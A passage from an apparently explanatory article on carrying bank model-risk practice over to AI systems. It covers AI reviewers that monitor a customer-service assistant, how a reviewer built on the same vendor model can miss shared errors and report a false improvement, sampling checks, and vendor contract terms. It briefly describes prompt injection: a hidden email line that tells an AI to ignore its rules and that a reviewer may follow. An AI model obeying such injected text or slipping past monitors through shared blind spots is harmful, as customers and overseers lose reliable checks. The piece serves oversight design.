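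The attraction of an AI reviewer is that it can read every reply. Suppose one reads all 20,000 of the assistant's monthly replies, but catches only half of the wrong ones and also flags 1% of the correct ones. In a normal month it raises 249 flags, of which 50 are real errors and 199 are false alarms. After the vendor's change, it raises about 347 if it also catches half of the new errors. The normal total typically varies by only about 16 by chance, so the increase is obvious in the first month. A person who read a sample of 300 replies and recognised half of the errors would probably have missed the increase.

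Now suppose the AI reviewer runs on the same vendor's model as the assistant, and the update makes both treat a cancelled fee waiver as current. The assistant offers the waiver to 200 customers, and the reviewer accepts all 200 replies. The reviewer still catches half of the old errors, so it raises 247 flags, two fewer than before. Wrong answers have tripled that month, but the reviewer's report suggests a slight improvement.

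Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text an AI system will read, such as a line in an email telling the assistant to ignore its rules. An AI reviewer that reads the email to judge the assistant's reply also reads the hidden instruction and may follow it.

The bank can reduce the overlap by using a different company's model as the reviewer, although different companies may have trained their models on much of the same text. It would probably gain more by giving the reviewer information that the assistant doesn't control. An AI reviewer from any company would have flagged the cancelled waiver if it had compared every quoted fee with the current fee schedule.

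People can then spend their time checking the AI reviewer, much as the OCC's old handbook suggested for money-laundering models. Suppose staff read 300 unflagged replies a month and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors. In a normal month, they have about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the AI reviewer misses all the new errors, about 1.3% of the unflagged replies are wrong, and staff who recognise every error have a 73% chance of catching the problem. The AI reviewer makes their sample slightly more effective by removing errors it can already find.

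The competence condition therefore applies to the AI reviewer as much as to human reviewers. The bank should list the AI reviewer in its model inventory, test it with planted errors, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. The AI reviewer can't resign or call a director if a finding is ignored, so someone with authority has to be responsible for acting on the issues it flags.

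### What AI developers could borrow

Bank practice is already reaching AI developers through their contracts. Mayer Brown says AI providers, among others, should pay attention to the framework because banks may need certain things from them to satisfy examiners. Another article in the National Law Review suggests contract terms that cover changes to AI functions, limits on the use of customer data for training, audit rights, cooperation in investigations, and liability for harmful actions. These lawyers sell advice on such contracts. The OCC does not require the terms, but they are still a practical list of what a bank lacks when it buys a model it can't inspect.

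Notice of changes is probably the most useful term. Suppose a developer gives the bank 60 days' notice of each update and keeps the old version running in the meantime. The bank can test both versions on its 400 questions and refuse to switch until the developer has fixed the 14 new errors. This resembles the parallel running that the Federal Reserve and the OCC recommended for adjusted models in 2011. A developer could do this for all its customers and learn about faults before they became widespread.

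A large bank may get such terms by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but a community bank probably can't, which limits how far good practice can spread through contracts. Supervisors could help by pooling what banks find. Otherwise, 50 small banks using the same assistant will each have to discover the same fault separately.

A developer could also invite outside evaluators to work inside the company, or hire an external auditor. Experience in banking suggests that either arrangement should specify in advance what happens when the outsider objects. JPMorgan's reviewers set conditions that nobody enforced, while the ECB's inspectors could restrict a model until the bank repaired it. An evaluator who works inside the company with full access but cannot delay a release would be closer to JPMorgan's reviewers, and an auditor who checks only that an evaluation took place would add even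 less.

### A good template or a poor fit?

One argument for using bank practice as a template is that much of it has nothing to do with statistics. Whatever the technology, a bank needs to know which systems it has, who owns them and what they may do. It also needs reviewers who don't gain from a quick approval and managers who act on their findings. For this reason, the OCC presents its framework as a supplement to existing risk management, and Morrison Foerster reports that the framework treats certain model risk principles as instructive for AI. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the main US financial regulators, reports that bankers and other participants at a May meeting asked for technology-neutral rules based on principles.

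One reason to think the practice fits AI poorly is that the agencies considered generative and agentic AI too new for their own guidance. American Banker's opinion article complained that this left bankers to work out many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. The practice also rests on assumptions that these systems violate. Validators expect a model to stay the same between reviews, to produce numbers they can later compare with outcomes, and to leave time for someone to decide whether to follow it. The loan score meets all three expectations, but an agent that answers customers and moves their payment dates may meet none.

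Capacity is another difficulty. If the bank with 12 validators uses 30 AI systems and each vendor updates its model every quarter, full validation after every update, at eight weeks each, would take 960 working weeks a year. The team has only 528, and it also has 300 other models to look after. The bank could rely mostly on automatic tests and save full validation for new systems and the riskiest changes. But its validators are not used to working this way, and someone would have to design and maintain the tests. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption is "often outpacing the ability to put the controls in place".

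Both sides are partly right because they describe different parts of the practice. Inventories, independent reviewers and enforceable conditions carry over to AI systems almost unchanged. Statistical tests carry over when someone can verify a system's results, which is possible for payslip readers and fraud alerts but not for every conversation. For agents, a bank needs permissions, rate limits and ways to stop the system, which come more from engineering and cybersecurity than from model validation.

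How well challenge and monitoring fit AI systems doesn't determine whether anyone will make banks do them. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the agencies to rescind policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that these policies leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats. An examiner can't issue a matter requiring attention for a departure from the OCC's framework unless it also involves a broken law or a material financial risk, and the assistant's 200 extra wrong answers a month would hardly threaten a large bank's finances. But Crowell & Moring notes that errors in messages to customers may breach consumer protection law, so an examiner might have a stronger case against a faulty chatbot than against a loan score that has lost the bank $1 million.
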